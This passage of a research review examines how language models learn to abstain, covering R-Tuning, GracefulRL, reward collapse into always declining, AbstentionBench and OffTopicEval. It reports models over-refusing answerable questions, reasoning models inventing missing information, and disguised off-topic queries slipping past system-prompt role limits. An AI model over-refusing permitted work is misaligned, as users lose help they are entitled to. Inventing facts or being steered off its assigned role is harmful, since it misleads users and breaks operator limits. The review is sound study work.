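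R-Tuning also did worse than selective answering after accuracy training in the comparison at matched coverage, although that comparison used only in-distribution questions.

### When the labels no longer fit

An R-Tuning label records whether a particular model could answer a question at a particular time. If a developer reuses the labels for another model, a stronger model learns to be unsure of facts it knows, while a weaker one learns to claim certainty about facts it doesn't know. On familiar ParaRel subjects, OpenLLaMA-3B got 36.2% of the questions right before training and LLaMA-13B got 41.5%. The two models' labels would therefore differ on at least 5% of the questions, and probably more, since each model likely knows some facts that the other doesn't.

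Further training of the same model can have a larger effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on ParaRel raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on new questions about the same subjects from 37.8% to 63.7%. If someone had labelled those questions before the training, at least 26 in every 100 labels would have been wrong afterwards. Some of the improvement may come from learning the expected form of answer, but the labels would still be out of date.

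The main version of R-Tuning is especially prone to this problem because its "unsure" examples contain the correct answer, so the same example can teach the model a fact and train it to express doubt about that fact. R-Tuning-R avoids this by leaving out the answer, but its labels can still go out of date if the developer later trains the model on other material. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether relabelling the questions during training would help. A tester can at least measure over-abstention without relying on the original labels, by making the trained model answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right.

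Questions that no model can answer don't have this problem. But a model can learn to recognise them by their wording, as happened in a study of robots.

### Learning words instead of evidence

In embodied question answering, a model sees images from inside a building and answers questions about them, as a household robot might. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 answerable questions from an existing benchmark and had people write the same number that can't be answered from the images. Some were about the contents of a closed box, or about "the white cabinet" in a home with several white cabinets.

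Fine-tuning seemed to work very well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, had declined 26.9% of the unanswerable questions before training and declined 83.3% afterwards. Wu and colleagues then changed or removed the images, and also trained two classifiers that read only the question:

| Method | Right choice between answering and declining |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 59.6% |
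| Fine-tuned with the correct images | 86.5% |
| Fine-tuned, random images | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuned on text alone | 86.5% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 85.9% |
| BERT classifier | 84.9% |

The images made almost no difference. Words such as "who" and "design" were enough to identify many unanswerable questions, probably because people tend to use them when asking about things a picture can't show, as in the unanswerable question "Who put the vase on the table?"

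Such cues fail when the same question has an answer in one scene but not in another. "What shape is the mirror?" can be answered in a room with one mirror, but needs clarification in a room with several. The fine-tuned model gave the same reply in both. When asked for the brand of a monitor, it declined even in a scene where the HP logo was visible. These are individual examples, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often such failures occurred or how they divided the questions between training and testing. Each question has five paraphrases, so if versions of the same question were in both sets, text-only methods would have had an extra advantage.

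The dataset pairs every unanswerable question with an answerable one, but the two are worded differently. A better pair would ask the same question about two different scenes. A model that didn't use the images would then give the same reply both times and fail every pair. Wu and colleagues recommend building such a dataset.

### Declining a topic and its subtypes

Researchers can also test what a model has learned by teaching it to decline one topic and then asking about related ones. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, did this with SELECT, a benchmark of 394 harmless concepts from YAGO, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. A model that has learned to decline questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

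The models have plenty of information about rivers, so when they decline questions on the topic, they are following an arbitrary rule rather than responding to a gap in their knowledge. SELECT therefore can't show whether a model's abstention depends on what it knows, but it does show where a learned rule for declining stops applying.

Vasisht and colleagues used three measures. Effectiveness is the share of questions about the concept itself that the model declines. Generalisation is the share of questions about its subtypes that the model declines. Specificity is the share of questions about its parent and sibling concepts that the model answers. Averaging their results for individual models gives:

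| Method | Effectiveness | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 74% | 51% | 85% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 94% | 73% | 75% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| The same, then training on preferred replies | 63% | 46% | 85% |

The prompting results cover six models, and the results for the other methods cover the four whose weights are public. Models declined less often for the concept's subtypes than for the concept itself. The difference was 21 to 26 percentage points with prompting and steering, but only 7 with supervised fine-tuning.

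Fine-tuning mostly made the models decline a wider range of prompts around the topic, so the smaller drop isn't clear evidence that it teaches a better understanding of the concept. On the same four models, fine-tuning scored 19 points higher than steering on generalisation and 17 points lower on specificity. The average of the two measures is 74% for both methods. A model that declined everything would have perfect generalisation and zero specificity, and fine-tuning moved the models some way in that direction. This may be what a developer wants if missing a subtype is worse than declining a harmless prompt on a related topic.

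The subtypes weren't entirely new either. For each concept, the fine-tuning data included 20 questions about the concept and 20 about its subtypes, all with replies that declined. Prompting with examples used two questions about subtypes, steering used five, and the plain instruction used none. The 7-point drop therefore measures transfer to new questions, some about new subtypes, after training had already shown that the rule covered subtypes.

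Vasisht and colleagues also tested whether models failed on subtypes because they hadn't learned how the concepts were related. For example, a model can't apply a rule about rivers to the Nile if it hasn't learned that the Nile is a river. Such gaps explained at most 35% of the failures.

Supervised fine-tuning had the smallest gap between generalisation and specificity on single concepts, but the largest on combinations of concepts, such as drinking alcohol in parks. The fine-tuned models declined about 90% of questions about narrower versions of the combination, but answered only 48% of questions about its parents and siblings. They may have learned to decline anything that mentioned either part of the combination. Steering had the smallest gap on combinations, at 10 points.

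### Which examples shape abstention

A developer's fine-tuning data usually covers many tasks, with abstention in only a small part of it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to find the examples that mattered most for abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example *z* and a measure of behaviour *f*, the influence is

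−∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *L* is the training loss on the example, ∇ marks the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the parameters change, and *H* describes the curvature of the total loss. Here *f* was the average log-probability of an abstaining reply to 300 separate questions, most of which had no known answer or a false premise. A positive influence means that giving the example more weight should make such replies more likely.

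Luo and colleagues ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples in this way for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from the top or bottom of the ranking and retrained the models with those examples deleted, counted twice or rewritten. When rewriting an example, they kept the user's prompt and replaced the reply, using a general statement that the model could not answer to strengthen abstention or an agreement to help to weaken it.

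Deleting the examples or counting them twice had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Rewriting them changed abstention in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting the same number of random examples. The results of adding abstaining replies to the data for OLMo2-7B were:

| Training data | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
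| Unchanged | 47% | 77% | 70% |
| Random examples rewritten | 50% | 73% | 70% |
| Top of the ranking rewritten | 60% | 71% | 70% |
| Bottom of the ranking rewritten | 63% | 68% | 70% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining. Rewriting made the model abstain more often but hardly changed its accuracy, so the extra correct abstentions came with about as many extra wrong ones.

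Many of the examples at both ends of the ranking had prompts that were hard or impossible to answer. One near the top asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original reply declined because Alice is fictional. One near the bottom asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original reply confidently compared them. Replacing a reply like the second with an abstention removes an example that teaches the model to guess. This may explain why rewriting the bottom of the ranking worked so well. For one of the four models, Gemma3-4B, rewriting the top worked better.

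Choosing prompts just because they looked unanswerable worked less well. Luo and colleagues used a direction in the model's activations, as Lavi and colleagues had done, to find the prompts that the model represented as most clearly unanswerable. Rewriting the replies to these prompts to encourage answering weakened abstention considerably, but rewriting them to encourage abstention added little. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of the original replies were already abstentions.

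The effect was also narrow, with recall rising most for unknown answers and false premises, the two reasons for abstaining that had determined the ranking. For questions with missing context, rewriting the selected examples was no more reliable than rewriting random ones, and often had a much weaker effect. Since the rewritten replies could fit any prompt, the difference must come from the choice of prompts. A developer who wants a model to abstain for several reasons probably needs examples of each.

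The choice of examples partly transferred between models, unlike R-Tuning's labels. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2 shared 42% of the examples at the top of their rankings and 50% at the bottom. Rankings overlapped less between model families, but examples selected with the smallest model still generally worked better than random ones on the other three. This makes sense if the examples matter mainly because of their prompts, since whether Alice from Wonderland has a social security number doesn't depend on the model.

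### How much the kind of shift explains

Luo and colleagues provide the clearest sign that the kind of shift matters. They tested the same trained models on several reasons for abstaining and found much larger gains on some than on others. Abstention seems to carry over more easily to a new subject than to a new reason for abstaining. R-Tuning kept a good part of its effect on new ParaRel subjects, and training on Li and Gu's payphone problem also taught a model to notice missing information in history and science. R-Tuning's near-perfect scores on unanswerable questions need answerable controls before they can count as the main counterexample to this pattern.

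The robot study found a weakness that a test on new subjects could easily miss, so it doesn't contradict R-Tuning. A model that declines questions containing "who" will seem to generalise to any new dataset in which such questions are unanswerable. It will fail only if the test includes answerable questions with "who" or unanswerable questions without it. Nobody has shown that R-Tuning's models would pass such a test.

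Some of the disagreement remains even when the shift is the same. R-Tuning's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on new ParaRel subjects ranged from −3.5 points with LLaMA-7B to +13.2 with LLaMA-13B. The scores also measure different things. AP rises with accuracy, while recall and SELECT's generalisation rate rise whenever a model declines more often. The evidence suggests that written examples can teach abstention that partly carries over to new subjects, though often with more over-abstention. Transfer to new reasons for abstaining is less certain, and the evidence does not establish that models learn a task-independent meta-skill.

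## Abstention taught by reward

To teach abstention by reinforcement learning, a developer sets rewards for correct answers, errors and abstentions. Choosing these rewards is easy, but training often produces a model that always abstains or never does. Few studies have tested the more balanced models on new kinds of question.

### The three-way reward

TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. To move the threshold, a developer can change the error penalty, or leave it at 1 and change the reward for abstaining, *r*. With the second method, answering pays when the chance *p* of being right meets this condition:

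*p* > (1 + *r*)/2

Zhang and colleagues, who compared TruthRL with selective answering, tried five values of *r*. At −1, where abstaining is no better than an error, the models answered almost everything. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9, although a model should then decline only if it has less than a 5% chance of being right. Raising *r* further, to −0.75, −0.5 and 0, made little difference. In theory, coverage should fall gradually as *r* rises.

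The training algorithm probably explains much of this. TruthRL uses GRPO, which draws a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only abstentions and errors, which earn −1, the division cancels out the size of the gap between their rewards, so the result is the same whether an abstention earns −0.9 or 0. On questions the model never gets right, any abstention reward above −1 therefore pushes it equally hard towards abstaining.

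### Why training collapses

#### Never abstaining

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a reply that the model never gives. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, on mathematics problems. Their prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, but the model gave that answer on only 0.03% of problems before training and never afterwards.

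They then fine-tuned the model before reward training on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reward training, this version declined 39% of the problems and got 57% of the ones it answered right, while the model that answered everything got 66% right. With about 100 test problems, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model had learned which problems to decline.

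#### Always abstaining

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain the opposite outcome. Suppose the model answers a question with probability *s*, and answering earns *m* points on average. Since abstaining earns zero, the expected reward is *sm*. The model sets *s* through an internal number *v*, where *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). Developers usually add a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the original model, whose value was *v*₀. Training then changes *v* in proportion to

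*s*(1 − *s*)[*m* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)]

The factor *s*(1 − *s*) multiplies both terms. When the model has almost stopped answering, this factor is close to zero, so the reward for good answers and the pull back towards the original model both almost disappear. The penalty that developers add to keep training stable therefore doesn't prevent the collapse.

This alone doesn't explain why a model would stop answering questions it knows. If every question had its own *v*, training would raise it for questions worth answering and lower it for the rest. But in a real model, questions share parameters. Che and colleagues simulated a mixture in which half the questions had a 90% chance of a right answer and half had a 20% chance, with an error penalty of 4.5. Answering earned an average of 0.45 points on the easier half and lost 3.4 on the harder half. Answering everything therefore lost almost 1.5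 points per question, and the quickest improvement was to answer fewer questions of both kinds. Even with a strong internal signal of which questions were easy, the policy ended up answering none, although the best policy would have answered 46.9%.

The average reward rises towards zero during this collapse, so the collapse looks like progress on a training graph. A developer has to plot coverage as well to notice it.

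GRPO also distorts the penalty for errors. When the model rarely answers, a group usually contains at most one answer, and dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves only the sign of that answer's reward. An error penalty of 4.5 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The probability of being right above which training encourages an answer falls from 0.82 to 0.5, so training encourages answers with a 60% or 70% chance of being right, which the developer wanted the model to withhold.

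Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using trivia questions and an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right, so it had not forgotten the facts. The median stayed at 1.000 when the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, which shows that the hard questions caused the collapse.

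A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps. It had recovered by step 7,900, though not on every question. A collapse may therefore be temporary, but few developers would train for that long. The researchers chose the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they restricted the model's first word to an answer marker or a refusal. They haven't tested refusals in free text.

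#### Predicting the collapse from accuracy

If the collapse happens when answering everything scores worse than abstaining, a developer can predict it by comparing the model's accuracy with the threshold. Jha and colleagues' results on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, fit this well. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Before training and without that option, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen-3-4B got 67.5% right. After training, the results were:

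| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Granite started declining most questions as soon as the threshold exceeded its accuracy. Qwen, whose accuracy was above all four thresholds, never did. The result in the first row isn't a failure, because abstaining can't beat a blind guess among four options, which is right 25% of the time. Each test had only about 100 questions. They came from the same dataset as the training questions, so the study doesn't show whether the abstention carries over to anything else.

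A maze experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* showed the same pattern. A small network could try to reach a distant goal for 1 point or walk to a nearby safe square for a smaller reward. Before this training, the network reached the goal about 20% of the time. It stopped going to the safe square when the reward there was 0.1, and went only there when the reward was 0.3 or more.

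The same comparison may explain why TruthRL has not collapsed. Its threshold is only 0.5, and Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions were easy enough, or came with enough retrieved evidence, for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining. Zhang and colleagues found that a TruthRL model still answered most TriviaQA questions.

#### Taking abstention out of training

Che and colleagues recommend a reward similar to RLCR's that gives more weight to correctness. During training, the model must answer every question and report its confidence, so abstention cannot take over. The system withholds low-confidence answers only after training. On the mixture that had caused the collapse, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. A linear probe supplied the confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that the model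 could have stated it in words. The method also brings back the problem of choosing a threshold that still works on new questions.

### GracefulRL

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* keeps abstention in training but changes the objective. Its method is called GracefulRL. For a given problem, let *R*, *A* and *E* be the shares of responses that are right, abstain and are wrong. If an abstention is worth *c*, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises *R* + *cA*, while GracefulRL maximises

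(1 − *c*) log *R* + *c* log(1 − *E*)

The logarithm of *R* falls without limit as *R* approaches zero, so a model that stops solving a problem receives an ever larger penalty. The second term similarly penalises a model that makes only errors.

The model writes 32 responses to each problem. The right answers share a total weight of 1 − *c*, the right answers and abstentions together share a further weight of *c*, and wrong answers get none. A single right answer among 31 abstentions would receive the whole 1 − *c*, although a smoothing constant in the language-model experiments halves this. If all 32 responses are abstentions, the method has nothing to reinforce. In the maze with *c* at 0.8, the method still collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not with 64.

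The logarithms also change which behaviour is best. Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of solving a problem and can choose only how often to answer. Then the objective is highest when it answers with probability

(1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*)

or always, if this is more than 1. When *p* is at least *c*, the model should always answer, as under the threshold rule. But below the threshold it should still answer sometimes. With *c* at 0.8 and a 20% chance of being right, it should answer a quarter of the time, whereas the threshold rule says never. GracefulRL thus protects the model's successes at the cost of some errors that the stated value of abstaining wouldn't justify.

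#### Results on mathematics

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 competition-style mathematics problems, all of which have answers. They mixed five values of *c*, from 0 to 0.8, each with its own one-sentence instruction about caution. In a comparison with *c* at 0.4, ordinary reinforcement learning made the smaller model abstain on every training problem. With GracefulRL, it gave right answers to 21% and abstained on 58%.

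The instruction strongly affected the larger model's answers. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, replacing the most optimistic instruction with the most cautious one reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. By contrast, the threshold in the prompt had hardly affected Terven and colleagues' reward-trained models.

This is a large improvement, but the cautious model still answered too often for its own scoring rule. It solved at most 17.8% of the AIME problems, so at most two thirds of its answers were right. Each abstention earned 0.8, so its average reward was at most 0.76, slightly less than if it had declined every problem. The formula predicts this kind of excess answering. The model would still be worth using for someone who needs answers to be only 60% reliable.

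The method also worked for Minesweeper. With *c* at 0.5, the model solved 77.4% of the longer test games and lost 6.0%. A model trained only to win solved 67.4% and lost 17.0%, so giving credit for running out of turns without hitting a mine helped the model solve more games as well as lose fewer.

#### The test on AbstentionBench

On AbstentionBench, the mathematics-trained model's mean F1 rose from 0.472 to 0.677 with more cautious instructions. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0.590, and declining every prompt gives a pooled score of 0.618.

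The paper doesn't say how it averaged scores across the 20 datasets. If each dataset counted equally, a model that always declined would probably score slightly below the pooled figure. For example, its F1 scores on two datasets with 20% and 70% unanswerable prompts would be 0.33 and 0.82, an average of 0.58, compared with 0.62 if both datasets had 45%. The most cautious setting therefore probably scores at least 0.06 higher than always declining. The instruction-tuned model is roughly level with always declining, and the setting with *c* at 0.2 is well below it.

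Every dataset includes answerable controls, but F1 alone doesn't show how the model handled them. On the pooled prompts, an F1 of 0.677 could come from declining 90% of the unanswerable prompts and 61% of the answerable ones, or from declining 68% of the unanswerable prompts and 26% of the answerable ones. The first model would be of little use, while the second would show real transfer from mathematics. Publishing the two rates would show which case is closer to the truth. The appendix has a chart of F1 for each dataset, but no results by reason for abstaining.

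The comparison with the instruction-tuned model is also uneven. The researchers counted an abstention by GracefulRL only if it gave the exact reply "I don't know", but they scored the instruction-tuned model with the benchmark's language-model judge, which also accepts a request for clarification or a correction of a false premise. This difference probably puts GracefulRL at a disadvantage. However, every prompt told GracefulRL to reply "I don't know" if it was not confident, so the test doesn't show whether it would abstain without that instruction.

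The reasons the model gave for abstaining on mathematics problems suggest that it had learned to recognise when a problem was too hard. In the published examples, it abstained after failing to find a method, reaching a contradiction or concluding that the calculation would take too long. Recognising that a question about history lacks a date is a different task, so even modest success on AbstentionBench would mean that the model had generalised to a new reason for abstaining.

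### Training on unanswerable mathematics

Other researchers have rewarded models for recognising unanswerable problems. According to *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), Song, Shi and Zhao showed in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning may invent a missing condition and answer with high confidence. They also built SUM, a training set of 50,000 paired mathematics problems, some of them made unanswerable. One problem defines *x* and then asks for *x*² + *y*, without having mentioned *y*.

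Liang and colleagues used SUM to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with about 30% unanswerable problems. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Problem | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | None exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explains what is missing |

Unlike GracefulRL, this reward requires a label for every problem. It also makes "I don't know" the worst possible reply to an answerable problem, however hard it is. It therefore teaches a model to spot flawed questions but discourages it from admitting a lack of knowledge or ability.

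Without the penalty for declining answerable problems, the model abstained too often. In one test, it declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones.

Before the reward training, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 4,600 written examples based on AbstentionBench. They also trained a version without this step. The table compares their models, and the payphone-trained model of Li and Gu, with the same models before training:

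| Model and test | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1 on Abstain-Test | 9.4% → 68.1% | 18.8% → 20.4% |
| The same, reward training only | 9.4% → 65.1% | 18.8% → 12.5% |
| Abstain-R1 on Abstain-QA | 30.0% → 40.1% | 15.3% → 16.8% |
| Abstain-R1 on SelfAware | 82.3% → 91.4% | Not reported |
| AbstentionOPSD (Qwen3-4B) on seven test sets | 47.0% → 86.1% | 0.0% → 3.2% |

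Abstain-Test takes its questions from SUM and from the same parts of AbstentionBench as the written examples, so it is not a new distribution for the full model. Abstain-QA is a better test of transfer, and the gain there was about 10 points instead of 59. Little of this gain came from declining more questions in general, since the share of answerable control questions that the model declined rose by only 1.5 points. The SelfAware result is weaker evidence because Liang and colleagues, following Song and colleagues, counted only the unanswerable questions.

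The second row of the table may be the most informative, because this version's extra training used only mathematics, while Abstain-Test also covers subjects such as medicine, ethics and world knowledge. Reward alone taught the model to decline far more of the unanswerable questions and fewer of the answerable ones. Some of the improvement must come from the SUM problems in the test, and Liang and colleagues don't give separate results for the other subjects. The model needed written examples to learn to say what was missing. Without them, it explained the problem correctly for only 8.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the full version.

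### Abstention without a reward or labels

AbstentionOPSD, the method Li and Gu used on the payphone problem, trains the model on responses it writes itself, as reinforcement learning does, but without a reward. Instead, training moves the model's probabilities for each word towards those of the instructed copy. Nobody has to label which answers are right or which questions are unanswerable.

Training Qwen3-4B for ten steps on the payphone problem worked better than giving it the instruction at test time. With the instruction, the model declined 74.8% of the unanswerable questions. A single pass over 1,120 problems, some answerable and some not, raised the rate only to 76.7%. Li and Gu attribute this lower rate to the answerable problems, which they say taught the model little. Training on 672 unanswerable problems gave 83.4%, close to the result from the payphone problem alone.

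Three of the seven test sets were outside the training distribution: mathematics and history questions from MMLU, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Each had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which is a good control because declining everything would have scored only 50%. Qwen3-4B's combined score for right answers and right abstentions rose from 63.0% to 83.3%. However, there were only 39 unanswerable history questions and 40 unanswerable science questions, so the 72.5% abstention rate for science has a margin of error of about 14 points.

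Despite these gains, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1% across all seven test sets combined. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached its best overall score of 80.4% after four training steps and then declined to 73.1% by the tenth, so a developer would need some way to decide when to stop training.

Li and Gu also checked whether the training had affected safety refusals. Qwen3-4B refused 98.4% of 64 harmful requests, up from 93.8%, and still refused none of 64 similarly worded harmless ones. The extra abstention therefore doesn't seem to have come from a general tendency to refuse.

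### Tests on familiar kinds of question

Some reward studies include answerable controls but test the model on much the same material it was trained on. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, rewarded models for ending their reasoning soon after noticing that information was missing. If a model's reasoning has *n* sentences and sentence *k* is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

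0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

A correct abstention after 20 sentences receives a reward of 0.625 if the model identified the gap in the fifth sentence. Stopping at the sixth sentence would have raised the reward to 0.92.

Researchers used a new reward to train four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, a set of mathematics problems with one quantity removed. On other questions from the same two benchmarks, the models correctly abstained about 15 to 18 percentage points more often. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Rewarding only correct responses also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by just 2 points, so the main benefit of the new reward was shorter reasoning. A simple penalty on length lowered accuracy by 9 points. In training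 and testing, the prompt included a warning that information might be missing, so these results provide little evidence about new subjects or prompts without a warning.

Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, studied a task that is harder to reward because no answer key or calculation can settle whether a response is right. The model had to judge whether evidence supported a causal claim, for example when the data left out people who had dropped out of the study. Yin fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on written examples, then trained it further using another language model's judgements as the reward.

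The test prompts told the model to act on an analysis, without inviting it to check the evidence. The original model correctly refused to act on 25% of 40 flawed analyses, and the trained model refused on all 40. The trained model wrongly refused 1.1% of 281 sound claims, compared with 8.9% for the original, so it was not refusing everything. But only five of those sound claims were held out from the training distribution, and language models rather than people rated the responses.

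A control experiment shows that such ratings can mislead. Yin trained another model on examples that paired claims with the wrong responses, and this model refused 91.1% of the sound claims. On the flawed analyses, the automatic judge marked 56.2% of the model's responses correct, but only 5% were accepted in the two rating sessions that Yin used for the main results.

The experiment also can't show that the reward taught the model anything. After fine-tuning on the written examples, and before any reward training, the model already refused to act on all 40 flawed analyses.

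## Released models whose training data is unknown

The researchers in the previous section knew which examples they had trained their models on. Nobody outside the company that trained a released model, such as GPT-6.2 or Claude, knows which examples of abstaining were in its training data. Outsiders can measure how well the model abstains on many kinds of prompt, but they can't tell which of those prompts are out of distribution.

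Suppose that, in an outside test, two models each give a wrong answer to half of the questions they should decline. On questions like those in its abstention training, the first model does so only 10% of the time, so most of what it learned has failed to carry over. The second does so half the time on familiar questions too, so its abstention is no worse on the test. Telling the two models apart requires their error rates on familiar questions, which only someone who knows what was in the training data can measure.

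Outsiders can still collect partial evidence by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, or by asking it the same question in two forms. These comparisons measure a real difference in behaviour, but it may not be the difference between how the model behaves on training data and on new data.

### AbstentionBench: comparing versions of a model

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench to test 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several Llama 3 models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores no longer show what leading models can do, but the comparisons between versions are still useful.

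Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable prompts that a model declines, ranged from nearly perfect on a dataset called Known Unknowns to close to zero on MediQ, where all information about the patient had been removed from the prompts. Known Unknowns may simply be easy, but it is also public, so developers could have trained on it or on similar questions. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

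Average recall hardly improved with size among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. Models that were more accurate on school mathematics problems also declined more of the problems with missing information, but on questions about outdated knowledge, the more accurate models abstained less.

#### What each training stage changed

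Kirichenko and colleagues could say more about Tülu 3, because its developers published the model after each stage of training. The developers started with a Llama 3.1 model that had only been pretrained. They first fine-tuned it on written examples, then trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the result.

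The first two stages improved recall for most reasons to abstain, but recall for missing context dropped sharply during fine-tuning on written examples. The final stage made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the written examples contained few prompts with missing context, and that a reward for checkable answers may teach a model to give a definite answer to everything.

The first explanation was possible only because Tülu's training data is public. The data also shows that some of the gains came on a kind of question, from CoCoNot, that the model had seen in training. If a company had trained Tülu and kept the data secret, an outsider might have mistaken those gains for generalisation.

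#### What reasoning training changed

Two further comparisons paired DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The first model in each pair is a reasoning model built from the second. They share an architecture and pretraining, so any difference should come from the reasoning training. Abstention was 24% worse on average after that training. It was worse even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects the training was meant to improve, and the reasoning models often invented information that the questions left out.

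Letting the models reason for longer didn't reliably improve their abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for o1 were mixed, and outsiders can't find out why because OpenAI doesn't disclose what the model's effort setting does.

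A language model judged which replies were abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it mislabelled 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers from every model, the measured gap between two models would be 76% of the true gap, so such errors don't explain the 24% drop. The judge could have created a false drop only if it made different mistakes on reasoning models. This is possible because the human-labelled sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which aren't reasoning models.

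These pairs are good evidence that training on answerable problems can make a model answer when it shouldn't, including on subjects outside that training. They don't show whether the original models had learned to abstain in a general way. This effect isn't inevitable, since later researchers, such as Li and Gu, have trained reasoning models to abstain much more often.

### OffTopicEval: the same question, plain and disguised

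Companies often use a system prompt to give a model a narrow job, such as scheduling medical appointments, and tell it to decline everything else. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested whether 20 open models would keep to such a role. They wrote 21 roles, each with 50 relevant queries, and used 3,351 factual exam questions as irrelevant queries.

A model that declines these harmless questions is following a rule, as in Vasisht and colleagues' tests with rivers, not abstaining or refusing for safety reasons. Lei and colleagues call the irrelevant queries "OOD", meaning out of domain (outside the assigned role) rather than out of distribution. A chemistry question is outside the role of an appointment scheduler even if the model's training data included thousands of chemistry questions.

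They also rewrote each irrelevant question to look as if it belonged to the role while still asking for the same thing. Results in English for some of the models were:

| Model | Relevant queries accepted | Plain irrelevant queries declined | Disguised irrelevant queries declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
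| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |

In the main comparison of 12 models, six accepted more than 95% of relevant queries, and the average across all 12 was 88%. On average, the 12 models declined 70% of the plain irrelevant queries and 26% of the disguised ones. For three of the larger models (Llama-3.3, Qwen-3 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3), the failure rate rose from 12.2% on plain queries to 83.0% on disguised ones. The paper's introduction gives the failure rate on disguised queries as 70.72%, but that is the increase in percentage points.

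The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two declining rates. A program that ignored the query and accepted a share *q* of everything would score 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 50%. Three of the 12 models scored below 50%. Mistral had the highest score but declined more than a quarter of the relevant queries. Larger models again did not reliably score higher. Qwen-3 with 8 billion parameters scored 79.3%, slightly more than the version with 235 billion.

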